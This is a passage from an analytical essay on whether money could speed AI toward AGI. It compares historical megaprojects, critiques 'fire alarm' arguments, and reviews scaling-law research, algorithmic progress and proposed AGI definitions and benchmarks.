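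### Programmes that began with more or less knowledge

Apollo had an easier start. Physicists had understood the mechanics of spaceflight for generations, and by the time Congress funded the programme in 1961 the Soviet Union had already sent a person into space. Most of the remaining work was building things. The Saturn V rockets accounted for $6.4 billion of the $19.4 billion total (not adjusted for inflation), and the first landing came eight years after the decision. Apollo is the strongest candidate for a programme in which money led directly to a result.

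The Human Genome Project had a finite goal that was easy to divide, since separate laboratories could read separate stretches of DNA. It was not a sprint by the standard of Levin and Maas, and nobody knows how fast it could have gone with fifty times the budget. The public project moved its deadline forward when the company Celera announced a rival effort in 1998, which is some evidence that it could have gone faster.

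The less successful programmes started with larger gaps in knowledge. When the war on cancer began in 1971, biologists did not know what turns a healthy cell into a cancerous one, and they identified the first human-type cancer genes in normal animal cells only later in the decade. Money could buy drug trials and laboratories, but nobody had a list of steps that would lead to a cure. An open-ended programme like this can still be worth funding. Wellerstein thinks it may be unfair to call the war on cancer a failure, because many cancers are now treatable and researchers learned a great deal.

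Japan's Fifth Generation project made a narrower bet. The government and the country's computer makers set out to build parallel machines for programs written in formal logic, hoping that these systems would reason and understand language. They built the machines, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers needed special ones, and logic did not turn out to be the main route to AI. Many engineers worked on the project in parallel, but all relied on the same assumption. DARPA's programme, which ran at about the same time, had a similar weakness because its managers misjudged how much they understood about intelligence.

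Energy research had a different problem. From 1974 to 2008 the US government spent almost as much on it as on the Manhattan Project and Apollo together. The technologies were fairly well understood, but according to the Congressional Research Service the programme had several goals that sometimes conflicted, including a diverse supply, commercial success and a clean environment. The bomb and the moon landing, by contrast, each had one customer, the government. *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?*, a Live Science article, reports that researchers writing in *Research Policy* in 2010 stressed that neither success had depended on firms and individuals adopting the results. An AGI project could resemble the bomb project, with one laboratory and one test of success. A project to bring about transformative AI would look more like energy research, because society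 changes only when people use the technology.

In the successful programmes, someone had already shown the central effect on a smaller scale. Enrico Fermi's team ran a controlled chain reaction before Roosevelt gave final approval for the bomb in December 1942. People had flown in space before Apollo, and biologists had read the complete DNA of viruses before the genome project. Nobody had made a comparable demonstration for a general cure for cancer or, in the early 1980s, for general intelligence in a machine. These differences were visible at the time, whereas the judgement that the science was or wasn't ready is partly hindsight, because people call a programme premature after it disappoints. Seven famous cases cannot establish a rule, but a government could check for such a demonstration before it funds a programme.

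The failures are also weaker evidence than they appear, because none was as large as a sprint. A budget of 0.4% of US GDP in 1983 would have been about $14 billion a year, roughly 140 times what DARPA spent on Strategic Computing. The war on cancer cost about a ninth of that share of GDP in its first three years, and energy research reached a quarter of it at its peak. The record therefore includes two full-size sprints, which both succeeded, and several smaller efforts that failed, but no full-size sprint that began too early. It does not rule out that Strategic Computing failed only because DARPA spent too little, though that seems unlikely, since no budget in 1983 could have bought the computers or the data that later AI systems used.

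### What a list of successes can prove

Levin and Maas expect AGI to need a last stretch of large-scale engineering, partly because the five projects they compare it to needed one. Besides omitting failures, their list omits what small groups achieved without megaprojects, so it can't show how often hard goals need large-scale engineering. If governments achieved ten of 100 hard technical goals through megaprojects, small groups achieved thirty, and nobody achieved the rest, a list of the successful megaprojects would show large-scale engineering in all ten cases. The list would be the same if small groups had achieved none of the other 90 goals or all of them.

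Powered flight is one of the cases left out. In December 1903 the Wright brothers flew an aircraft they had developed with about $1,000 of their own money. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had received $50,000 from the War Department, but his machine had crashed into the Potomac river nine days earlier. The Wrights had concentrated on how a pilot could control an aircraft, which Langley had neglected. Like AGI, the aeroplane had to be built, not just discovered, and a small team that understood the problem better succeeded before a richer one.

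Three of the five projects on the list, LIGO, the Large Hadron Collider and the Human Genome Project, also provide little evidence about sprints. They needed large machines or large teams, but they ran for ten to nineteen years on modest annual budgets. They show that science can end in a long stretch of engineering, but not whether ten times the money would have shortened that stretch much. Only the Manhattan Project and Apollo come close to testing that.

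Levin and Maas could reply that the bomb also began with what Wellerstein calls table-top science, yet it took more than six years and a vast industrial effort to get from fission to a weapon. The same project often involves both cheap discoveries and expensive engineering. For AGI to arrive without a runway, most of the engineering would have to be finished before the decisive idea, which is the reverse of what happened with the bomb. This could happen, because companies build large computers for other reasons. The historical cases make a runway plausible, but they give no good reason to call its absence "quite surprising", as Levin and Maas do.

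### Could insiders tell that the goal was near?

Levin and Maas hope that a good measure of progress could act as a "fire alarm" for AGI. They take the phrase from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, who argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that there will be no such alarm. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those who sat with two actors pretending not to care responded only 10% of the time. Five of eight groups of three real students did nothing.

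Yudkowsky concludes that people often ignore smoke because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He expects no event to remove the embarrassment of acting on AGI in the same way. In a passage quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), he says people can therefore either act without an alarm or wait until it is too late to help much.

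Yudkowsky writes that important technologies often seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the scientists closest to the work. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he produced one three years later.

Both stories are less straightforward than they sound. Wright's remark comes from a 1908 speech, given when he was already famous, in which he recalled what he had said after a discouraging season of glider tests. Fermi's figure comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, who remembered Fermi calling a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when a colleague pressed him, putting it at ten per cent. Szilard was worried enough to help persuade Albert Einstein to write to Roosevelt that same year. So the insiders disagreed,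 and the doubters changed their minds fairly quickly. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account, quotes the assessment made after experiments in the spring of 1940. By that assessment, nobody had definitely proved that a chain reaction was possible, but they were even further from disproving it, and the signs were more favourable than before.

Once physicists had a roadmap, their forecasts became much better. In 1941 the MAUD Committee expected material for a bomb in about two and a half years, and it took about four. In August 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, promised a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945 and, if experiments went well, implosion bombs in the second quarter of that year. The implosion test came about two weeks after the end of that quarter, and the uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August. Yudkowsky's examples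 come from before this stage, so they suggest that insiders can fail to see a runway coming, but not that they would fail to recognise one after reaching it.

Experts can also wrongly believe that a runway has begun, as the managers of Strategic Computing and the scientists who promised a quick victory over cancer did. Yudkowsky lists only people who thought success was further away than it was, so his list has the same kind of flaw as Levin and Maas's list of megaprojects. A complete record would also include experts who thought success was closer than it was, and they might well outnumber those who thought it was further away.

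One reader of the essay gives the example of rolling a twenty-sided die until a one comes up. The expected number of rolls left is always twenty, even just before the last one. If AGI depends on a single unpredictable discovery, even a perfect forecaster's estimate of the time left may not shrink as the date approaches. On a runway it should shrink, because each solved sub-problem leaves fewer to solve. Expert forecasts in which AGI stays the same number of years away are what one would expect without a runway, although careless forecasters would produce them too.

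In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) disputes the idea that people need an alarm at all. She argues that alarms also work in other ways, for example by giving cautious people an excuse to leave, and that weaker signals, such as surveys of AI researchers, can have some of the same effects. People took precautions over the ozone hole, genetic engineering and nuclear weapons, she notes, without any single moment when worry became acceptable. These examples show that societies can respond gradually, but a gradual response could come too late in a sprint, where a rival might need only a few years. Supporters of Yudkowsky can also reply that most dangers are hard to handle precisely because they have no alarm.

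Another commenter notes that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood. This suggests that the six signs could be useful even if they are not very accurate. If governments agreed beforehand what to do when, say, four of the signs appeared, officials could act without first persuading everyone that AGI was near.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Marta Halina and Joseph Martin raised an early objection to comparing AI with the Manhattan Project in their 2019 essay "Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project (and One Way It Is)". Levin and Maas cite it when they concede that AI's basic science was less mature than the Manhattan Project's. That criticism is about timing and may not always hold.

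Gibbons makes a more lasting criticism in her September 2026 article. She finds the comparison useful as a warning about concentrated power, since an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the heads of a few AI companies can decide alone to release a powerful model. But a nuclear weapon does its damage when a government uses it, whereas much of the harm from a released model would come later, from many users with their own purposes. This difference does not affect the claim that money can speed up the last stage of research, but it does mean that an AGI sprint would not end as the Manhattan Project did, with a few weapons in the hands of one government.

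The bomb project is also a less attractive model than people who call for a new Manhattan Project tend to assume. According to Wellerstein, secrecy kept most of Congress ignorant of the project but did not keep out Soviet spies. The project succeeded as engineering, but its sponsors were wrong about the race they thought they were in. They started the work because they feared a German bomb, yet Germany never committed the resources for a real production programme. By the time Germany surrendered, the target had become Japan.

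AGI has no known equivalent of the bomb's critical mass, and this is the biggest difference between the two for judging how close a runway is. Frisch and Peierls got the critical mass wrong by a factor of about 77, but they knew which quantity to calculate, and every later measurement could improve the estimate. AI researchers have not agreed on any quantity that would mark the arrival of AGI. After OpenAI announced GPT-3, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton joked in a post, quoted by Levin and Maas, that extrapolating from its performance gave the answer to life, the universe and everything as "just 4.398 trillion parameters" (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Without a real figure of this kind, the sponsor of an AGI project could spend money for years without knowing whether the project was halfway there.

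## Can AI progress now be predicted from its inputs?

If AI researchers know the size of a language model and the amount of text it will learn from, they can predict fairly accurately how well it will guess the next word. They cannot calculate how large a model would have to be to count as AGI. Levin and Maas list a known production function and fast feedback among their six signs of a runway. Predictions of next-word accuracy are the best evidence that AI research now has a production function, although the sponsor of a sprint would be paying for abilities rather than for that accuracy.

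### Predicting a language model's error

A language model begins by learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Researchers average the loss over many tokens. A model with an average loss of 2 typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14%.

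A scaling law predicts the loss from the inputs. The usual form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains even with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The term with N is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss added by limited data. Researchers train many models of different sizes, record their losses and choose the five constants that fit best.

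Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2020 that the loss of language models falls predictably with scale over many orders of magnitude. They also advised developers to increase parameters much faster than data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at the same rate. Developers had meanwhile trained several early models on too little text, according to Lourie, Cho and colleagues in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supports Hoffmann's advice and reports that later researchers traced much of the disagreement to details of method, such as which parameters to count.

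In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of Hoffmann's more than 400 original results by measuring the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and found that Hoffmann's formula did not fit them well. The fitting program had stopped too early, and Hoffmann's team had made the fit worse by rounding β in the published text. The team had also reported a margin of error so narrow that it would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify. The table gives the original constants before rounding and the corrected ones.

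| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team trained on its own advice, had 70 billion parameters and about 20 training tokens for each of them, or 1.4 trillion in all. The corrected formula gives

L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

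Now suppose a developer makes both the model and the data ten times larger. Training compute is roughly 6ND floating-point operations, so it rises a hundredfold. The formula gives

L = 1.8172 + 0.0366 + 0.0324 = 1.8862

The loss falls by less than 5%, even though more than half of its removable part is gone. In general, halving the removable part takes about 49 times as much compute.

Hoffmann's original constants give losses of 1.92 and 1.81 for the same two models. At the larger size the two formulas differ by 0.08, almost as much as the improvement the corrected formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. Mistakes in dividing compute between parameters and training tokens have a much smaller effect. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's team used. By the corrected formula, a developer who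 followed the 70-token advice at Chinchilla's scale would need only about 17% more compute to reach the same loss.

Researchers still have trouble fitting these laws. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in the most widely used fitting method, which DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft have all adopted. Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they found no usable law. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 it was accurate. A scaling law therefore describes what a skilled team can get from its compute, so a government that bought the same machines but hired inexperienced staff should not expect the same results.

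OpenAI relied on scaling laws when it built GPT-4, and its 2023 report described forecasting the model's loss from far smaller runs. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's average success on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from runs with a thousandth of the compute (recounted in Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*). But OpenAI noted that performance on individual problems could get worse with scale even while the average improved smoothly.

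### From loss to abilities

Models trained on the same data to the same loss tend to have the same abilities. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on this finding from earlier research, and add that it holds even when those abilities are hard to predict. So a developer may be able to predict the next model's loss without being able to predict its abilities.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, performance either fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to extrapolate or showed no trend. Small changes in method could also change the results. On one test of common sense, performance rose and fell irregularly in one group's experiments but followed a clean scaling law in another's. Changing the text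 used to measure the loss could even reverse which training data looked better.

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, got much better results by predicting test scores directly from compute. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and fitted the formula

−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are new constants for each test. On twelve popular tests, their forecasts for models with up to 6.7 times more compute were wrong by about two percentage points on average. The largest average error on any test was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems.

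These findings are compatible. Krajewski's team kept the data and the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, and when fitting the formula it left out models that scored less than five points above chance. Leaving those models out is a sensible way to get a stable curve, but it means the method forecasts an ability only once it has begun to appear. A sprint to AGI would depend heavily on abilities that no model yet has.

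An ability can seem to appear suddenly because errors compound over a long task. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task about 0.5% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish it about 61% of the time. Someone who measured only finished tasks would see almost no successes and then a jump. Measuring single steps would give an earlier warning, provided researchers already knew which steps mattered.

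Several teams are looking for such warnings. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolates across a roughly 18-fold increase in compute, using task-specific measures that change more smoothly than accuracy. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces formulas with a neural network trained on the records of earlier models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. These methods may well make forecasts for known tests routine, but they do not remove the differences between developers. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), models with similar training compute still differ substantially in what they can do, partly because developers choose their data and later training differently.

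### The returns to reinforcement learning

Much of that later training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a reward for success adjusts its parameters. Developers had no established scaling law for it when Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one (a GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip). They gave models mathematics problems with checkable answers and measured the pass rate on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. Their formula can be written as

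R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, R_max is the ceiling, and C_mid is the compute that achieves half the possible gain. The exponent b sets how steeply the curve rises. If b is 2, about the value for their best method, doubling compute from C_mid achieves 80% of the possible gain. Doubling it again raises that to 94%, leaving little for further compute to add.

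The team fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters and used it to predict the next 50,000. The results followed the prediction closely. They also did so for a larger model, where the team fitted the curve to 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. Three repeated runs gave a margin of error of about 0.02 on the ceiling. This was a real test of prediction, although it extended to only two to three times the compute used for fitting.

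The performance ceiling depends on the training method. In one version of the method, using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Before that discovery, a forecaster could have fitted a curve very closely to the older method's results and concluded that no amount of compute would get past 0.52.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, show how hard it is to tell whether a ceiling is near. They compared Khatri's curve with one in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same gain, without limit. Over the first 200 steps of training, the two often fitted almost equally well. When the team continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, a model trained only on mathematics kept closer to the unlimited curve, while a model trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Forecasts for mathematics tests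 were reliable, but those for coding and planning were much less so. Early results would therefore hardly help the sponsor of a sprint, who would badly want to know which curve applied.

Researchers have begun to combine the scaling laws for pretraining and reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess because they could check every move and train many models, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, with little compute. The loss after pretraining predicted performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained for longer also improved faster during reinforcement learning. The best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning grew with the compute budget, rising from 5% to 32% for one small model. The team saw a similar pattern in a single mathematics model, but chess puzzles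 have one correct answer and very simple rules, so these numbers may not apply to frontier systems.

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested longer extrapolations in two video games. They checked their scaling laws at ten times the compute, then used them to plan a run at a hundred times. They could not reliably extrapolate the raw game score. Elo ratings, which measure how often one player beats another, were much more predictable when the team compared agents on identical copies of a game. Each tenfold increase in compute added roughly 220 to 240 points, enough on the usual Elo scale to beat the weaker agent in nearly 80% of comparisons. A developer could therefore predict that a new agent would be better than the old one without knowing what it would score. Zheng and colleagues also doubt that scaling laws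 exist for every environment, because in one game the best model size sometimes shrank as compute grew.

Companies report smoother results from their own systems. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes steady gains from reinforcement learning, including on tasks the model had not seen in training. Outsiders cannot easily check this, and a company has an obvious reason to publish its best results. Still, the claim is broadly consistent with what academic teams have found on problems with checkable answers.

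A model's pass rate can also rise while the range of problems it can solve narrows. Cheng and colleagues often found that training made a model more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt, but that the model solved fewer problems when it had 1,024 attempts at each. On one planning task, however, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. A sponsor would therefore need to know whether a forecast rise in scores would come from new abilities or from more reliable use of old ones.

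### Better algorithms

Developers also improve their methods, so they need less compute to reach the same result. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has used an estimate that this algorithmic progress makes each unit of compute about 3 times as effective each year, with a range of 2 to 6. In December 2025, Epoch put the figure at about 6, with a range of 1 to 50.

That range is too wide to plan with. If efficiency improved 6-fold each year, the compute needed for a fixed goal would fall by a factor of 216 over three years. At 50-fold it would fall by a factor of 125,000, and at 1-fold it would not fall. Even a sponsor who knew how much compute AGI would take with today's methods could not say whether a project due to finish in three years would need all of it or a tiny fraction.

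Individual companies can improve much faster than the field as a whole. Meta says that after nine months of rebuilding its pretraining methods, it could match the capabilities of its earlier model Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. This is a large gain if the comparison is fair, but some of it may have come from adopting methods that rivals already used.

An annual rate also describes only how quickly methods have improved under past conditions. A sponsor needs a production function, which would show how much faster they would improve with twice as many researchers or experiments. That depends on the λ of the earlier worked example, which measures the loss from duplicated research, and published estimates of λ are poor. More compute would probably help, since experiments now cost developers more than their final training runs do, according to Lourie, Cho and colleagues.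 But some improvements depend on somebody noticing the right detail, as with the more precise numbers in Khatri's work. A larger budget makes such discoveries more likely, but it doesn't make their timing predictable.

### How quickly researchers learn from an attempt

Feedback is fastest when a program can check the answer. A computer can run code against tests in seconds, and a proof checker can verify each step of a formal proof. Khatri and colleagues worked on problems of this kind, mostly mathematics with some code. They left longer tasks, such as those in which a model acts over many turns, to future research.

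Training can take far longer when each attempt is slow. Khatri's longest run on the smaller model took 7,400 training steps. A model can attempt many problems at once within a step, but each step builds on the previous ones. In sequence, 7,400 steps would take about five days if every attempt took a minute, and about 20 years if every attempt took a day, as a laboratory experiment might. Khatri's team used a method that lets attempts lag up to eight steps behind the training, which would at best reduce the 20 years to about two and a half.

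Developers can get around such delays by simulating physical processes, breaking a long task into short parts that a program can check, or starting with a stronger model. In Khatri's experiments, the larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement-learning compute. All of these methods depend on skills learned from quick tasks carrying over to slow ones. Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics sometimes improved performance in other subjects and sometimes damaged it, with opposite results for different models trained on the same data. Fast feedback in code and mathematics is therefore good evidence of a runway for similar work, but much weaker evidence of one for the other work AGI would have to do.

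Pretraining has a slower rhythm. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, but argues that runs longer than about nine months are inefficient. A developer with a fixed finishing date can do more computing by starting earlier, but then has to use older chips and methods. If technology improves at a continuous rate g per year, a run of T years is worth

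T × e^(−gT)

which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch assumes that algorithms improve 3 times a year and that chips give 1.35 times more computing per dollar each year. This makes g equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, and the best length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months and expects developers to reach the limit around May 2027, though it could be as early as August 2025 or as late as September 2029.

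The answer depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. With Epoch's newer central figure of sixfold a year, the same formula gives less than six months. It gives more than three years with no algorithmic progress, and less than three months with 50-fold progress a year.

A 3.5-year sprint would have time for fewer than five successive training runs of 8.6 months each. The team could run many smaller experiments in parallel, and more chips would let it finish a run of a given size sooner. But if something important became visible only in a full-sized model, the project would have very few chances to learn from it. Faster algorithmic progress would favour shorter runs and so give the team more chances. This is one reason a project might do better to spend heavily on experiments before it commits most of its chips to a single model.

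### Which inputs have a usable production function?

The table ranks the main inputs by how well a sponsor could plan with them.

| Input | What more of it buys | How well researchers can predict the return |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute and data | Lower loss | Well, if a skilled team keeps its method fixed |
| Pretraining compute | Higher scores on tests that models can already partly pass | Often to within a few points, over several times more compute |
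| Reinforcement-learning compute, on checkable problems | Higher pass rates | Well over two to three times more compute in mathematics, less well elsewhere |
| Reinforcement-learning compute, on long or physical tasks | Unclear | No established law |
| Researchers and experiments | Better algorithms | Poorly, since even the past rate of improvement is very uncertain |

AI research therefore has a production function for part of the work, and a better one than Levin and Maas had in 2020. A developer can tell a sponsor what loss to expect from ten times the compute, and can often forecast scores on familiar tests. These forecasts are enough to plan the next model but not a route to AGI, because no formula connects loss or test scores to AGI. Better algorithms are also the input with the least predictable returns, and they could change the required compute by orders of magnitude.

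## Do researchers agree on what remains to be solved?

AI researchers mostly agree on a method, but they have much less theory to explain why it works, and they disagree about what it still lacks. The disagreement matters most for a runway, because a roadmap is one of the six signs that Levin and Maas propose, and a field can agree on a method long before anyone can draw up a roadmap.

### Agreement on a method

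In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called research in a settled field "normal science". Researchers take some past achievement as their model and work on puzzles, meaning problems they expect the accepted methods to solve. Before that stage, rival schools argue about the foundations. Kuhn also noted that scientists can share a model without agreeing on why it works. He added that the most pressing problems, such as a cure for cancer, may not be puzzles, because they may have no solution.

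AI research has become much more like normal science since about 2012, when deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) began to beat other methods at recognising images. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A Narrowing of AI Research?*, found that the range of topics in AI papers had stopped growing, and that companies worked on a narrower range than universities and focused more on deep learning. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, found that researchers were testing their systems on fewer and fewer datasets, and that datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the uses they counted. Both studies predate ChatGPT, and because they rely on published work, they may miss what companies try in private.

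Koch and Peterson (2024) argue in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that after AI funding collapsed in the 1980s, US government agencies pushed researchers towards benchmarks, shared tests with a numerical score. Researchers could then agree on which system was better without agreeing on what intelligence is. If Koch and Peterson are right, AI researchers united around a way of measuring progress, and they will tend to neglect whatever their benchmarks leave out.

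A shared method would help a sprint, because new staff could contribute sooner and teams could reuse each other's tools. But most teams would then depend on the same method working, just as the five approaches all relied on one assumption.

### A theory of why it works

Theory allowed bomb physicists to calculate the size of something nobody had built. A simple formula for the critical radius of a bare sphere of uranium-235 is

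R ≈ π√(λ_f λ_t / 3(ν − 1)) − 0.71λ_t

Here λ_f is the average distance a neutron travels before it splits a nucleus, λ_t is the average distance between collisions of any kind, and ν is the average number of neutrons each split releases. With modern values of about 16.9 cm, 3.6 cm and 2.64, the formula gives a radius of 8.5 cm and a mass of about 48 kilograms, close to the accepted 46. Physicists could measure all three quantities on samples far too small to explode.

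Deep learning researchers usually find out what a system can do by building it, and even basic facts have surprised theorists. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels on a set of training images with random ones, leaving no pattern to learn. Standard networks still fitted the training set almost perfectly, by memorising it. This ruled out an older explanation, that networks do well on new images because they lack the capacity to memorise the old ones, but the experiment did not provide a new explanation.

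Some theory has been useful for planning large training runs. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, used the mathematics of very wide networks to work out how training settings should change as a model grows. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters, transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion, and got better results than OpenAI had published for a GPT-3 model of that size. Their method helps train a model well but does not predict which abilities the model will have.

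Engineers can manage without a full theory. Steam engines worked for more than a century before thermodynamics explained them. But their builders could improve them gradually and sell each version, whereas the sponsor of a sprint wants to reach a particular point by a particular date. Without a full theory, the sponsor has to rely on a list of what is missing.

### Attempts at a list

The most detailed early roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), did not require a theory of intelligence. It proposed copying a human brain in three stages: scan it, turn the images into a model of its cells and connections, and run the model on a computer. It also listed the technologies needed at each stage. The computing power required depended on how much detail the model had to include. A model of neurons as simple spiking units needed about 10^18 operations per second, one with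 detailed electrical behaviour about 10^22, and one that included the cells' chemistry about 10^25.

This is close to what Levin and Maas want, even though the largest uncertainty spans a factor of ten million. Progress has been real but slow. In 2024 a scientific consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. The leading AI companies took a different approach, which the roadmap doesn't help with.

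Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) tried to cover every approach in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. They proposed seven scenarios as milestones, such as learning unfamiliar video games, understanding a story, and walking into a stranger's house and making coffee. Researchers with different theories could all use these scenarios as tests, but because the tests weren't tied to any one theory, a funder could not use them to decide which research to pay for first.

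Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), replaced a single threshold for AGI with a scale. A "competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" the 99th. The team placed ChatGPT at the lowest level, "emerging" AGI. The scale makes arguments about AGI clearer, but the team did not provide a test for when a system has reached the next level.

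In the same year, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, split the problem into ten steps and gave each a probability. Their target was AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and most of their steps concerned chips, robots, wars and regulation. Only two were clearly research problems. They gave a 60% chance of finding the necessary algorithms and, if that succeeded, a 40% chance of finding a way for AI to learn faster than people do, which makes 24% for both. Their reason for the 60% was that "No one knows how to do it", although they considered progress promising. Their first step therefore covers nearly all of the roadmap that a sprint would need.

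*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a measurable goal. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score is based on ten equally weighted broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence built on a century of test results. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

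| Ability (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

Both models scored zero on memory storage, which means neither could learn something new and retain it. Hendrycks and colleagues think this may be the most important bottleneck. Developers work around it by giving a model a very long text to read each time it is used, or by letting it search a database. The team calls these workarounds "capability contortions" and argues they fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

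Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, considers the framework a major improvement over single benchmarks but objects to the equal weights. A system that could retain nothing would lose only ten points, and he doubts that anyone should call it generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead uses averages, such as the geometric mean, in which strength in one ability cannot make up for the absence of another. If GPT-5 gained perfect memory storage and nothing else, its ordinary average would rise from 57% to 67%, and its geometric mean from zero to about 61%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of the criticism and recommend publishing the whole profile as well as the total.

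With either way of averaging, the list identifies weak abilities but not which to fix first, whether fixing one would fix others, or what research would do it. One problem may also cause several of the low scores. Still, the list is good evidence that people who disagree about methods can agree on many of the things AI systems do badly, since its 33 authors range from the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio to Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of deep learning.

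### What happened to the missing abilities?

A list of weaknesses can go out of date quickly. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that language models could not reason about new situations. He based this partly on ARC, a set of visual puzzles on which the best system scored 43% and people averaged 84%. Scores on the original version had stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these tests.

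The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, looks more like a collection of small video games. Nobody tells players the rules or the goal, so they have to explore, work out how each game behaves and plan their moves. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designed the test, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve every game, while the best AI systems in March 2026 scored below 1%.

Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had two scores on the same test, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model remembers.

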